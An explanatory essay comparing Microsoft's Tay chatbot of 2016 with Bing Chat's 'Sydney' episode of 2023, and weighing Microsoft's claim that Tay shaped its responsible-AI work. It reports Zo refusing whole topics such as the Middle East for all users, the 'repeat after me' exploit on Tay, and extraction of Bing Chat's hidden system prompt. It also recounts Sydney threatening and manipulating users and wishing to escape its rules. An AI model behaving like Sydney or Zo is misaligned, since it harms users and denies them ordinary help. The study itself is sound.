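# What Microsoft learned from shutting down Tay in 2016, and how it handled Sydney in 2023

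## Tay in 2016 and Sydney in 2023: what happened

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as an experiment. Users steered it into racist and sexist posts, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened Bing Chat, a chatbot in its search engine Bing, to a restricted group of users. In some conversations it called itself Sydney and insulted the user, made threats or declared love. Microsoft kept Bing Chat running but limited the length of conversations. Within days, some observers compared the episode to Tay, after which Microsoft had publicly promised to learn from what went wrong.

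### Tay, March 2016

Tay grew out of XiaoIce, a chatbot that Microsoft released in China in 2014. According to a New York Times report that appears in Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*, millions of young Chinese exchanged messages with XiaoIce every day. They often turned to it after a break-up or the loss of a job, and often told it that they loved it. In a post quoted in the BBC's March 2016 news report *Tay*, Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, wrote that about 40 million people used XiaoIce, and that its success had made the company wonder whether such a chatbot would be as captivating in a very different culture.

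Microsoft aimed the English-language version at Americans aged 18 to 24, the main users of mobile chat services in the country. Its research arm and its Bing unit built Tay together. Tay's website, which Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) quotes at length, described the chatbot as research on "conversational understanding" that would also entertain people with casual talk. It also carried a slogan that journalists later repeated many times, "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets."

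Tay was available on Twitter and the messaging apps GroupMe and Kik. It wrote like a flippant 19-year-old. When a user asked who had created it, Tay replied that a team of scientists in a Microsoft lab were "what u would call my parents". Vanian (2016) recorded the exchange in a launch-day report, *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence*. Other early posts joked about marijuana. Improvisational comedians wrote some of its material.

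The abusive posts began the same day. Tay denied the Holocaust, praised Hitler, blamed George W. Bush for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and used a sexual insult for Zoë Quinn, a game developer who had already been the target of an online harassment campaign. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, attributed at least part of the trouble to the way Tay kept users talking by repeating what they wrote. A user could therefore supply the words of an offensive post. But not every offensive reply repeated the user's words. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism", a reply reproduced in TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it*.

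Tay gained more than 50,000 Twitter followers and sent more than 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). Over the roughly 16 hours that Tay was running, that is about 100 tweets a minute, far more than a few members of staff could have read as they appeared. Just after midnight on 24 March, Tay posted a farewell about humans needing sleep. eWeek reported that a banner on Tay's website attributed its absence to a busy day and said it would return soon. Microsoft deleted most of the offensive tweets, but users had already saved and circulated screenshots.

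Neither the farewell nor the banner mentioned abuse. Microsoft's first statement to the press, on 24 March, called Tay a machine learning project, conceded that some of its responses were inappropriate and promised "adjustments". According to Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016), a spokesperson then told BuzzFeed News that some users had coordinated to provoke such responses. On 25 March, Lee wrote in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that the company was deeply sorry for the tweets. It had prepared for many kinds of abuse, he wrote, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", and would bring Tay back only when it was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent.

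Tay returned by accident five days later, on 30 March, when Microsoft switched the account back on while testing the software. Tay posted about smoking drugs in front of the police, then fell into a loop, sending the sentence "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* (Meyer, 2016) describes how these messages took over the Twitter feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took Tay down again and made the account private. It never relaunched Tay, and in December 2016 it released a replacement chatbot, Zo.

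### The parts of Bing Chat

By 2023, the way developers built chatbots had changed. Bing Chat used a large language model, a program that has processed an enormous quantity of text and uses the patterns in it to estimate which words are likely to come next. It builds a reply by repeatedly adding likely words until the reply is complete. WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023) compares it with the autocomplete function in email. Developers usually train such a model further by rewarding replies that people rate as polite or helpful and penalising offensive ones. No one writes the replies in advance or can tell from the program's code what it will say.

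A model in this state can continue almost any text in almost any voice, so the developer gives it a role, usually through a system prompt. This is a set of instructions, hidden from the user, that the software places before every conversation. A discussion of Bing Chat in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, reproduces several lines from Microsoft's version. In them, Microsoft told the model that "Sydney" was the chat mode of Bing search and instructed it to introduce itself as Bing and not disclose the name Sydney. BGR reported that Microsoft confirmed the rules were genuine and explained that Sydney was the internal code name of an earlier chat project.

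A persona is the consistent character that a chatbot presents through its name, its manner, and the feelings and attitudes it expresses. Tay's persona was a joking teenager. Microsoft intended Bing Chat to be a friendly search assistant, but some users met a far more emotional character, which became commonly known as "Sydney". The same model produced both the assistant and Sydney.

The last term is "turn", which Microsoft defined in a blog post of 17 February 2023, under the heading *The new Bing & Edge*, as one exchange containing both a user's question and Bing's reply. A language model normally receives the earlier turns again with each new message, so something a user wrote at the start can affect a reply an hour later. Bing Chat had a button with a broom icon that cleared the conversation, after which the model began again from the system prompt.

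### Bing Chat, February 2023

Microsoft presented the new Bing on 7 February 2023 as a remaking of web search. It had a commercial interest in the result because Google dominated search, and ChatGPT, which Microsoft's partner OpenAI had released in November 2022, had shown how many people would use a conversational program. In its announcement, Microsoft (2023) estimated that half of the world's 10 billion daily search queries went unanswered because people asked complex questions that search engines were never designed to answer. The company suggested practical uses, such as asking for a five-day itinerary for Hawaii or whether a particular Ikea sofa would fit into a 2019 Honda Odyssey.

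The chatbot ran on a new OpenAI language model, an early version of GPT-4, which Microsoft connected to its search results through a system called Prometheus. After testing a prototype in India, Microsoft opened a limited preview with a waiting list and planned to extend it to millions of people within weeks.

Users extracted Bing Chat's system prompt almost immediately. A Stanford student did so on 8 February. The next day Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student from Germany, obtained what looked like the same list of rules and posted it on Twitter. Five days later he asked Bing Chat what it knew about him. The chatbot, which could search the web, listed his personal details correctly and then called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* describes this exchange and a harsher one, in which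 the chatbot told Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him. Those messages then disappeared from the screen, but Lazar had recorded them.

By 14 February there were enough complaints for Pringle (2023) to report, in *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say*, that the chatbot picked arguments and seemed confused about what year it was, wrongly insisting in one exchange that it was still 2022. It also claimed to a journalist at The Verge that it had spied on Microsoft employees through their webcams, but there was no evidence of this.

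O'Brien's Associated Press article, *Is Bing too belligerent?*, recounts a long conversation in which Bing Chat complained about earlier press coverage of its errors and denied having made them. When the reporter asked it to explain itself, it became more hostile. It called him ugly, compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, and claimed to have evidence linking him to a murder in the 1990s. At one point it produced a toxic answer, erased it within seconds and offered a fun fact about a breakfast cereal mascot instead.

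Microsoft responded on 15 February with a review of the first week, also headed *The new Bing & Edge*. The preview had reached testers in more than 169 countries, and by Microsoft's count 71 per cent of them had given the AI-written answers a "thumbs up". The company acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies outside its "designed tone". O'Brien, however, found that it turned defensive after only a handful of questions about its mistakes, so the problem was not limited to long sessions.

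The best-known conversation took place on the evening of 14 February, when Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, talked to Bing Chat for more than two hours. Roose (2023) described it in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, which the newspaper published on 16 February with the full transcript. The transcript is better evidence than the screenshots because readers can see what came before each reply.

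The conversation began with ordinary questions, and Bing Chat at first declined to reveal its rules. Roose then brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the personality a person hides, and asked the chatbot to describe its own with as little filtering as possible. Presenting its answer as an experiment, the chatbot wrote that if it had a shadow self, it would be tired of its rules and would want to be free, powerful and alive. After further questions, it listed more extreme wishes, including making a deadly virus, and an automatic filter appeared to delete that message.

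About an hour in, the chatbot said that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with Roose. When Roose answered that he was happily married, it wrote that he and his spouse did not love each other, and it kept returning to the subject when he tried to change it. To see whether it would still work as a search assistant, Roose asked for help buying a rake. It gave sensible advice with links, then went back to asking for his love. Roose acknowledged that he had pushed the system on purpose and said that most people would never use it this way. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose he did not know why the chatbot had declared its love.

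On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft capped conversations at five turns per session and 50 turns per day. Bing Chat also began ending conversations when users asked about its feelings. The preview kept growing, and WHYY soon afterwards quoted Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, as saying it had a million testers. Microsoft later loosened the caps and renamed the product Copilot.

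### The two systems side by side

| | Tay | Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 23 March 2016 | 7 February 2023, as a limited preview |
| Setting | Mostly public posts on Twitter | Private chats on the Bing website |
| Purpose | Entertainment and casual conversation | Search, planning and writing |
| Place within Microsoft | Research experiment | Flagship product |
| Technology | Older chatbot technology, mostly undisclosed | Large language model from OpenAI, connected to web search |
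| Intended persona | Flippant 19-year-old | Friendly search assistant |
| Reported misbehaviour | Racist and sexist posts | Insults, threats and declarations of love to individual users |
| Main response | Offline after about 16 hours | Conversation limits after ten days |

The difference in setting also affects the evidence. Anyone could read Tay's tweets until Microsoft deleted them, but outsiders know about Bing Chat's behaviour only from conversations that users chose to publish, and people rarely publish uneventful ones. These reports establish that Bing Chat gave hostile replies, but not how often.

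Much less information is available about how Tay worked. Microsoft did not say at launch which AI techniques it had used. It disclosed only that it had built Tay using anonymised public data, AI and material written by its comedians, and that Tay would record conversations to tailor its replies to particular people. The slogan about getting smarter suggests that users' messages changed the stored system while it was running, but Microsoft never published an explanation of how this happened or how much the system changed in 16 hours. Tay could have repeated a user's words without any such change. Many users got Tay to post what they wanted by telling it to "repeat after me", and it remains unclear whether Microsoft had built in that command or Tay had learned it from conversations.

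In his apology, Lee attributed the episode to a specific vulnerability but did not identify it, as the BBC pointed out at the time. It is also unclear what safeguards Tay had. Ingram reported that Microsoft had apparently installed no automatic filter for racist terms and common expletives. Yet Tay gave safe, canned answers about some subjects, such as Eric Garner, whom New York police had killed in 2014, so someone had prepared for at least a few topics. Later on the first day, Tay sent several nearly identical tweets in favour of gender equality, which led some journalists to suspect that Microsoft's staff had started writing or editing its posts.

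## Influence: Microsoft's claim that Tay changed how it builds AI

Days after it released Bing Chat, Microsoft claimed that Tay's failure had pushed it to work seriously on the safety and ethics of AI, and that this work had allowed it to release a much more powerful chatbot without long hesitation.

Three kinds of evidence would support Microsoft's claim. The first is a lesson from Tay that Microsoft stated before it knew what its next big chatbot would be. The second is a standing practice based on that lesson, such as a review that new products must pass. The third is a decision about Bing Chat that can be traced to the lesson or the practice, such as a feature that developers changed because a reviewer had Tay in mind. A precaution against a failure like Tay's is weak evidence on its own, since companies take precautions for many reasons.

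### The account Microsoft gave in 2023

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave the fullest version of this claim in an interview for *Bing’s Revenge + Google’s AI Faceplant*, an episode of the podcast Hard Fork dated 10 February 2023. This was three days after Bing Chat launched and four days before Roose's long conversation with it. The week had gone very well for Microsoft. Google had just shown a rival chatbot, Bard, which made a factual error in its demonstration, and Google lost about $100 billion in market value.

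In *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now*, Mollman (2023) quotes Scott as saying that the lesson from Tay was to "really get serious about responsible A.I. safety and ethics", rather than never to try such a thing again. Scott called Tay "one of the catalyzing events" for that effort. He said that Microsoft had since tried to write down principles for AI and build them into its work, and not only for marketing. As a result, he said, there was less resistance inside Microsoft to OpenAI's new model than one might imagine, and staff knew what they had to do "to ensure that we could launch it with confidence".

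The argument has three premises: Tay prompted serious work on responsible AI, the work produced usable procedures, and the procedures justified confidence in Bing Chat. Each could be false even if the others are true. Microsoft might have built good procedures for reasons unrelated to Tay, or built them because of Tay and still missed what would go wrong in 2023. Scott's point was also partly about speed, since he credited the procedures with reducing opposition to a launch, which is different from making the product safer.

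He was fairly careful about the first premise, describing Tay as one catalysing event among others, and he admitted that Microsoft would probably still make mistakes with Bing. He also knows about the events of 2016 only second-hand, because he came to Microsoft from LinkedIn, which Microsoft had not yet bought when it released Tay.

Mollman went further than Scott, crediting Tay in his article with setting Microsoft up to move quickly on its partnership with OpenAI, in which it invested $1 billion in 2019 and another $2 billion in 2021. Scott explained the partnership differently later in 2023, in *Kevin Scott*, an episode of Tools and Weapons, the podcast hosted by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. He said he was sceptical at first but changed his mind when he saw OpenAI's evidence that its models became predictably more capable with more data and computing power. That evidence is a sufficient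 reason to invest, and it has nothing to do with Tay.

The second statement came from Sarah Bird, who led 85 people on the engineering side of Microsoft's responsible AI work. "Tay was a very important learning experience in the company," she said in *Bird’s eye view*, a CTech interview of 8 August 2023, six months after the reports about Sydney. She gave much the same explanation as Scott for how Microsoft could release GPT-4 products so fast, saying the company had spent years building tools and rules that it could reuse for each new application.

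CTech's article also states that Microsoft established Bird's whole department because of Tay. That claim is the journalist's, and Bird doesn't make it in any of her quoted remarks. Tay could have been an important lesson for Microsoft without being the reason the department exists.

### Nadella's remarks on Tay

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, talked about Tay several times in 2016 and 2017. These remarks are better evidence than the 2023 interviews because he made them before he had Bing Chat to defend.

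Satya Nadella spoke about Tay on 30 March 2016 at Build, Microsoft's developer conference, the same day Tay accidentally came back online. According to the official transcript, *Satya Nadella and Terry Myerson* (2016), he had just said that AI should add to human abilities, protect privacy and security, include more people, and get "the best of humanity, not the worst". He said Tay "was not up to this mark". Microsoft was going back to the drawing board, while it kept its Chinese and Japanese chatbots, XiaoIce and Rinna, running and tried to learn why social bots worked differently in China and Japan.

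Nadella's speech bears on the first premise because he presented Tay as an example of a product that had failed to meet Microsoft's principles, rather than as the reason for having them. He said the principles were already guiding the company's work on Skype's translation feature and its digital assistant Cortana. However, the week between Tay and the speech was long enough for Tay to have influenced what he chose to say.

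In June he published an essay in Slate, "The Partnership of the Future". ASU News' *In the news* (2016) summarises it as a framework for relations between people and AI, with a proposal for more comprehensive rules and the hope that people and AI together could reduce poverty, disease and ignorance. Four years later, IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* treated the essay as a direct response to Tay and as the origin of Microsoft's internal policies. This is plausible, since the essay appeared three months after Tay. But as chief executive he had plenty of other reasons to write about AI ethics in 2016, when he was trying to put AI into every part of the company's business.

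Nadella was most specific in a September 2016 interview with Quartz, where he said one of his biggest lessons from Tay was the need to build AI "that is resilient to attacks". He compared Tay's users to people who launch a DDoS attack, flooding a website with traffic to bring it down. Software companies build their systems to withstand such attacks, and he argued that an AI system should likewise withstand a "corpus attack", in which people pollute the text it learns from so that it picks up the wrong things.

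He also partly defended the release. He said that Tay was a research prototype, which Microsoft had never presented as a finished product like Windows 10, but that the press no longer made that distinction. He accepted that a public release made such coverage unavoidable. The episode had left the company asking what quality assurance means for a system like this, and whether to release it to the general public immediately or to "launch in a different corpus first and watch".

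Nadella described the answers to these questions as techniques that Microsoft was still improving. When the interviewer asked what the company had concretely done to make AI ethical and accountable, he talked about principles and making developers conscious of their choices. He did not want to think of it as keeping a scorecard. Six months after Tay, Microsoft had stated a lesson, but its chief executive did not name a procedure for enforcing it.

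Microsoft's claim became slightly stronger the following year, when Nadella said at the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh* that Tay had "really influenced our design principles", as Shepherd reported in *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*. He said the first requirement was to foresee attacks. He also said Microsoft was accountable for making AI behave properly, and was working on how to test this and how to keep AI from losing control. His remark about Tay is the clearest statement from the period that it affected the principles, and Nadella was the person best placed to know.

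Other links between Nadella and Tay depend on how journalists interpret his remarks. In a later speech, he mentioned the difficulty of models that "learn from the corpus of human data available". IT Pro's *Satya Nadella* describes this as a light reference to Tay. It may have been one, but the remark applies to nearly every language system.

### Zo, the successor

Microsoft released Zo in December 2016, nine months after Tay, so it was the first product that could reflect any of these lessons. Like Tay, it was an English-language chatbot for casual conversation, modelled on XiaoIce. It started on the messaging app Kik, where only the recipient sees a bad reply unless they share it. This more sheltered start is consistent with Nadella's question about where to launch first.

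A more noticeable change was that Zo avoided sensitive topics. It refused to discuss the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, whether the user's remark was hostile, friendly or neutral, but it would discuss Christianity. The Hustle's *Why, though?* recounts that it would not discuss the Middle East even with a user who said they lived there. In 2018, the journalist Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin called Zo "politically correct to the worst possible extreme".

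Her objection went beyond irritation with the chatbot. Avoiding a whole topic protects the company from an offensive reply, but it penalizes users for whom the topic is part of ordinary life. Someone who mentions a trip to see family in Beirut gets the same refusal as someone trying to provoke a racist remark. Zo also treated religions unevenly, which made the problem worse.

Zo also produced offensive replies. In July 2017 a BuzzFeed News reporter was chatting with it about healthcare when it said that the Qur'an was very violent. In the same month it told Business Insider that Windows was spyware. The BuzzFeed reporter had not raised religion, which suggests a weakness in avoiding topics by watching for them in users' messages. Microsoft may have tightened the restrictions afterwards, since Stuart-Ulin described the refusals a year later.

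Microsoft kept Zo running despite these replies until 2019, then withdrew it from one platform after another. Zo is the most convincing case of Tay's influence on what Microsoft did later. It directly replaced Tay within a year, and its main new feature, avoiding discussion of politics and religion, corresponds to what had gone wrong with Tay. Even here, the link is an inference from timing and design.

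When Microsoft released Zo, the bot held the company's record for the longest continuous conversation with a chatbot, 1,229 turns over nine hours and 53 minutes. A long conversation was an achievement for a social bot, and Tay's failure had given Microsoft little reason to think otherwise, because users could get an offensive tweet from Tay in a single exchange. In 2023, by contrast, Microsoft limited Bing Chat to five turns per session.

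### The committees, principles and standards

The "responsible AI" that Scott and Bird talked about consists of several bodies and documents, which Microsoft created over about six years.

| Body or document | Date | Function |
|---|---|---|
| FATE research group | 2016 | Research on the social effects of AI |
| Aether committee | 2016 | Advice to senior leaders on AI and ethics |
| AI principles | 2016, in six-part form from 2018 | General aims, such as fairness and accountability |
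| Guidelines for conversational bots | 2018 | Advice to developers who build chatbots |
| Office of Responsible AI | 2019 | Company-wide rules and review of risky projects |
| Responsible AI Standard | 2019, revised 2022 | Requirements for teams that build AI systems |

All of this falls in or after the year of Tay, so the dates are consistent with the first premise but do little to confirm it. CTech dates the founding of FATE (Fairness, Accountability, Transparency and Ethics) to 2016 but gives no month, and if Microsoft founded the group before 23 March, it could not have been a response to Tay. The month is also missing for Aether (AI, ethics and effects in engineering and research), which Eric Horvitz, then Microsoft's research director, and Brad Smith founded in 2016, according to the *Aether Committee* page of Horvitz's website. The page counts 2017 as the committee's first year, which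 may be why IT Pro dates its creation to 2017.

The most explicit statement that Tay led to these bodies comes from outside Microsoft. The World Economic Forum's *4 lessons on designing responsible, ethical tech* (2021) summarises a case study of Microsoft that the Forum wrote with an ethics centre at Santa Clara University. According to the Forum, Microsoft apologised publicly for Tay where another company might have looked for someone to blame, and its employees saw a chance to build ethics into AI at many levels of the company. That effort, it says, led to the 2018 principles and then to the structure that applies them, including Aether, the Office of Responsible AI and the Standard.

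The Forum studied the company's practices at some length, which makes its account more credible. But the summary cites no memo, meeting or named witness to show that Tay led to the principles. It also begins the story earlier, in 2014, when Nadella became chief executive and encouraged a "growth mindset", the idea that people and organisations improve by learning from failure. If that culture explains why Microsoft reacted to Tay as it did, then Tay prompted the reforms but was only part of their cause.

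Microsoft's 2020 summary, *Our approach to responsible AI*, dates both the company's first AI principles and Aether to 2016 and describes them as industry leadership, but does not mention Tay. Horvitz does not mention Tay either in his history of Aether, the committee he founded. These omissions are weak evidence against a connection, because companies seldom advertise an embarrassment. Still, Nadella had talked about Tay in public, so nobody at Microsoft had to treat it as a secret.

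Microsoft's training material *Prepare for responsible AI* describes Tay as an early lesson in how people can exploit machine learning, one that "reinforced the need to anticipate misuse". "Reinforced" is a weaker claim than "caused". The text in its present form dates from after the Sydney reports, since it refers to Twitter as X, a name the platform adopted in July 2023.

Much of what the procedures contain points to other concerns. The Sensitive Uses review, which Aether set up and the Office of Responsible AI now runs, is a good example. A project goes to a special committee if its use or misuse has a significant probability of doing one of the following:

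- causing an individual serious physical or psychological injury
- affecting someone's legal position or access to things like credit, jobs, housing or education
- restricting human rights, such as privacy, freedom of expression or freedom from discrimination

The committee can give guidance or block a release, and its reviews have led Microsoft to turn down some customers or limit what it sold them. Most of these criteria fit facial recognition, lending and policing better than a joking chatbot, though "misuse" does cover what happened to Tay. But the review depends on someone predicting the harm, and Microsoft had failed to predict what would happen to Tay.

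Bird's examples of the Standard likewise came from cases other than Tay. To explain fairness, she cited the Gender Shades study, which found that face-analysis software was less accurate for some groups than for others. She then described a lending model that is accurate but still reinforces existing inequality. Only her third kind of fairness, concerning language that demeans or stereotypes a group, would have applied to Tay. In its 2018 guidelines for bots, which are closer in subject, Microsoft told developers to guard against misuse. But by then it was selling tools that other companies used to build chatbots, so it had a commercial reason to publish such advice regardless of what happened to Tay.

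IT Pro's article describes the task of Natasha Crampton, who led the Office of Responsible AI, as writing safeguards "to prevent a repeat of Tay". But Crampton does not mention Tay in the remarks it quotes. She talks about bringing in people with different perspectives, about customers who combine Microsoft's tools with their own cameras and databases, and about doing for AI what the company had done for privacy and security.

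The second premise, that the work produced procedures, is much easier to support, although they took a long time. Aether could only advise. Bird said that the first version of the Standard was "not very actionable", because it required teams to make a system fair without explaining how. In the spring of 2020 Microsoft was still testing the Standard with selected groups, and Crampton expected to extend it to the whole company in 2021. For roughly five years after Tay, Microsoft had principles and advisers but no detailed rules that every AI team had to follow, though it had such rules by the time it built Bing Chat.

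### From the procedures to Bing Chat

Microsoft used these arrangements on the model behind Bing Chat. Crampton told Microsoft's UK news site that OpenAI delivered the model in the summer of 2022 and that Microsoft immediately gathered testers to probe it in its raw form, before combining it with web search. Aether also commissioned a study of a pre-release version of GPT-4. According to Horvitz's page, groups of experts from across the company spend weeks or months on such studies, and this one gave product teams guidance months before the model became generally available. Microsoft is not known to have done anything comparable before releasing Tay.

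It is harder to find a decision about Bing Chat that followed from any of this. The published accounts describe who examined the model, but not what they recommended or what the product team changed as a result. Still, two features of Bing Chat look like lessons from Tay.

The first is the limited preview, which resembles the staged release that Nadella considered in 2016. But a waiting list also helps ration an expensive service, and neither Scott nor Bird attributed the waiting list to Tay in these interviews.

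The second is attention to hate speech. Bird explained that Microsoft had a 20-page guide, written for expert linguists, on how to classify hateful language. Her team turned it into instructions for GPT-4, which could then score conversations automatically, almost as well as humans and much faster. Tay lacked this kind of test. The problems in the best-known Bing Chat conversations were mostly threats and declarations of love, not racist slogans. Microsoft may have learned how to prevent the earlier failure. But OpenAI had its own reasons to train its models against racist output and had released ChatGPT before Bing Chat existed, so it is uncertain whether Tay led to the improvement.

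On 17 February, a week after the interview in which Scott spoke of confidence, Crampton issued a statement about Microsoft's approach to AI. Bove (2023), in *Microsoft thinks its increasingly disturbing A.I. projects…*, quotes her as saying that the company considered responsible AI from the earliest stages of design, so that controls were "baked into the system being built, not bolted on at the end". On the same day, Microsoft capped the length of Bing Chat's conversations. It added this control after release, in response to behaviour that its earlier controls had not prevented.

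Scott may have meant only that Microsoft expected mistakes and trusted itself to correct them quickly. If he meant that it could predict how Bing Chat would behave, he was proved wrong within a week. Bird's account fits the weaker reading. She said Bing Chat "was not fully tested until it reached the users", and that after the launch her team looked every day at examples people had sent in, searched for patterns and made adjustments, sometimes by rewriting the system prompt. Scott similarly told Smith that it is very hard to know what a product needs until people use it. A company can hold this view without ever having released Tay, and acting on it leaves the first users to discover the failures. Bird said of Sydney in August that researchers and linguists were still working out when a chatbot's humanlike behavior crosses a line.

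Microsoft's commitment to the procedures was also uneven while it relied on them. Neowin reported that Microsoft had laid off its entire Ethics and Society team, whose job was reportedly to tie the responsible AI principles closely to product design. Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the rules.

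## Adversarial users: who was held responsible for each failure

Microsoft attributed both failures partly to what users had done. In 2016 it called the users involved in Tay's failure attackers, but in February 2023 it thanked those involved in Sydney's for testing the product.

How far a user's behaviour excuses the developer depends on what the user was trying to do. Four kinds of people appear in the two episodes:

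- a coordinated group of attackers, who pick a target together and try to make it produce abuse
- a single person probing limits, often a researcher or journalist, who wants to find out what the system will do under pressure
- someone using the product for a purpose its developer had not planned, such as chatting with a search assistant for company
- an ordinary user, who wants what the product offers and asks for it in an ordinary way

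Attackers share the blame for what they cause. People who probe limits are harder to blame, because they often expose faults a company needs to know about, and ordinary users have done nothing wrong. Motives are hard to establish from a screenshot, so it is more practical to ask whether someone with no wish to cause trouble could plausibly have sent the same messages. If so, the developer has to deal with the reply, no matter who sent them.

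### Peter Lee's account of the attack on Tay

Microsoft's explanation changed over two days. It first attributed the problem to Tay's learning, without mentioning any wrongdoing by users, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016): "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." On the same day, a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of research, called it "a coordinated attack by a subset of people".

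Durusau (2016), in *"Not Understanding" was Tay's Vulnerability?*, reproduces the paragraph in which Lee made his case. Lee admitted the oversight and wrote that the attackers had exploited a vulnerability in Tay. He called the resulting tweets "wildly inappropriate and reprehensible" and wrote that Microsoft took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time".

Lee gave no evidence of coordination in that paragraph, such as a forum where people had planned the attack or a count of the accounts involved. The claim is plausible, and New America's later analysis, *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, also refers to concerted efforts by internet trolls. But coordination explains only why there were so many offensive tweets so quickly, not why Tay would write any, since a single user was enough to get one.

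The vulnerability matters more, but Lee did not identify it (The Next Web, 2016). Without knowing what it was, nobody outside Microsoft could judge whether the oversight was excusable, because that depends on how hard the flaw was to find. Microsoft had a reason to withhold the details while it still hoped to bring Tay back, since they would have helped other attackers. That reason no longer applied once the company replaced Tay with Zo.

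Lee also wrote, in the passage quoted by Neowin, that before the launch the team had built a lot of filtering, studied how diverse groups of users got on with Tay, and stress-tested it "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". That is an odd purpose for a stress test, because a tester checking whether a conversation is pleasant will behave like a friendly user instead of trying to get Tay to write something vile. Lee's claim that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse suggests that it did some testing for abuse too, but he gave no examples.

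He accepted "full" responsibility only for a failure of foresight, not for the decision to let Tay post in public without anyone checking its tweets first. He also wrote that the tweets did not reflect how Microsoft had designed Tay. The BBC took him to mean that Tay's views came from nurture rather than nature.

Lee both blamed the attackers and apologised, which was a coherent position. A bank that leaves its vault unlocked is the victim of a robbery, but it has also failed its customers.

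### "Repeat after me"

The unnamed vulnerability was most likely the phrase "repeat after me". flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), a blog post from the days after the shutdown, describes the usual sequence. A user told Tay to repeat what came next, Tay agreed, the user sent an offensive sentence, and Tay posted it. The user then took a screenshot of only the last message, so it looked as if Tay had come up with the sentence itself.

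The blogger analysed tens of thousands of tweets and concluded that dictation was almost always the cause. On this view, Tay had learned nothing from its abusers. The post compares Tay to a shop's card reader that still accepts the test cards its engineers used, a flaw that somebody will eventually discover.

Two other investigations support this explanation to different degrees. The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had written. The blogger treats this as the same conclusion, but "many" is weaker than "almost always". Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student at George Mason University, argued that Tay used rules from ALICE, an open-source library for scripted chatbots, or from something similar. He thought Microsoft had added some rules against trolls but left in an old one that made the chatbot repeat things. Thomas inferred this from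 outside Microsoft, which never published the design that could confirm it.

Some of Tay's offensive replies do not fit the pattern. The Guardian found one, a remark about Ricky Gervais and Hitler, at the end of a long and fairly banal conversation. The blogger dismisses this as a stretch, since the newspaper could find only a couple of such examples among nearly 100,000 tweets. But when another user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. New America's analysis explains this kind of answer as word association. The program could identify "Holocaust" as a noun and connect it with material from its training or from later conversations, without understanding any of it.

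Users probably dictated most of Tay's offensive tweets with "repeat after me", but not all of them. The exceptions matter because they include an offensive answer to a question about the Holocaust that a schoolchild could ask in good faith, unlike a request to repeat a racist slogan.

It also matters where the command came from. If Microsoft built it in, the "vulnerability" was a feature working as designed on a public account. Fortune noted that chatbots had repeated users' statements for years, citing SmarterChild, an early instant-messaging chatbot. A tester told to embarrass Tay would probably have tried the command early on. If Tay instead learned the behavior from users, Microsoft could more easily have missed it, but the company had released a system that strangers could teach new behavior. In both cases the mistake was more basic than Lee implied with the phrase "this specific attack".

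### Whether Microsoft should have expected the abuse

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* that Microsoft could not excuse itself by saying it had not predicted the attack. Their argument concerns learning software, which they define as any software that changes its own program in response to its interactions.

Conventional software has fixed code at release, and its team can usually trace an error to the code that caused it. Learning software keeps changing after release, so its developers cannot be confident about how it will behave. Miller and colleagues conclude that such software always has the kind of vulnerability Lee described. Developers may not know what the next attack will be, but they should expect one and limit the damage beforehand. Adapting the legal maxim about ignorance of the law, Miller and colleagues write that "ignorance of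 a program's future behavior is no excuse".

In 2008, eight years before Tay, the same three scholars had written that not knowing how a program will eventually behave is an ethical lapse. They held responsible the people who train or deploy a program as well as those who design it. By that standard, the users who fed Tay its slogans were partly responsible, but Microsoft had an additional responsibility because it had released learning software to the public.

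Miller and colleagues also argue that Lee's defence counts against him, because if Microsoft installed filters and ran stress tests, it knew that Tay could cause harm. They call the shutdown "reactive, not proactive", and argue that people should have monitored Tay closely for at least the first 24 hours to keep offensive tweets from reaching the public. The attackers would then not have known whether they had succeeded, and would have lost the audience that made the attack worthwhile. They think it would have been even better for Microsoft to control Tay's input and experiment on volunteers. They doubt that a university ethics board would have approved the experiment as Microsoft ran it.

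Tay tweeted so fast that, to monitor it, Microsoft would have had to make it much slower or offer it to far fewer people. Miller and colleagues would presumably accept that, since they want developers to limit such software's contact with the public until it has been thoroughly tested. But Microsoft wanted a different experiment, in which a broader group of users was supposed to make Tay better.

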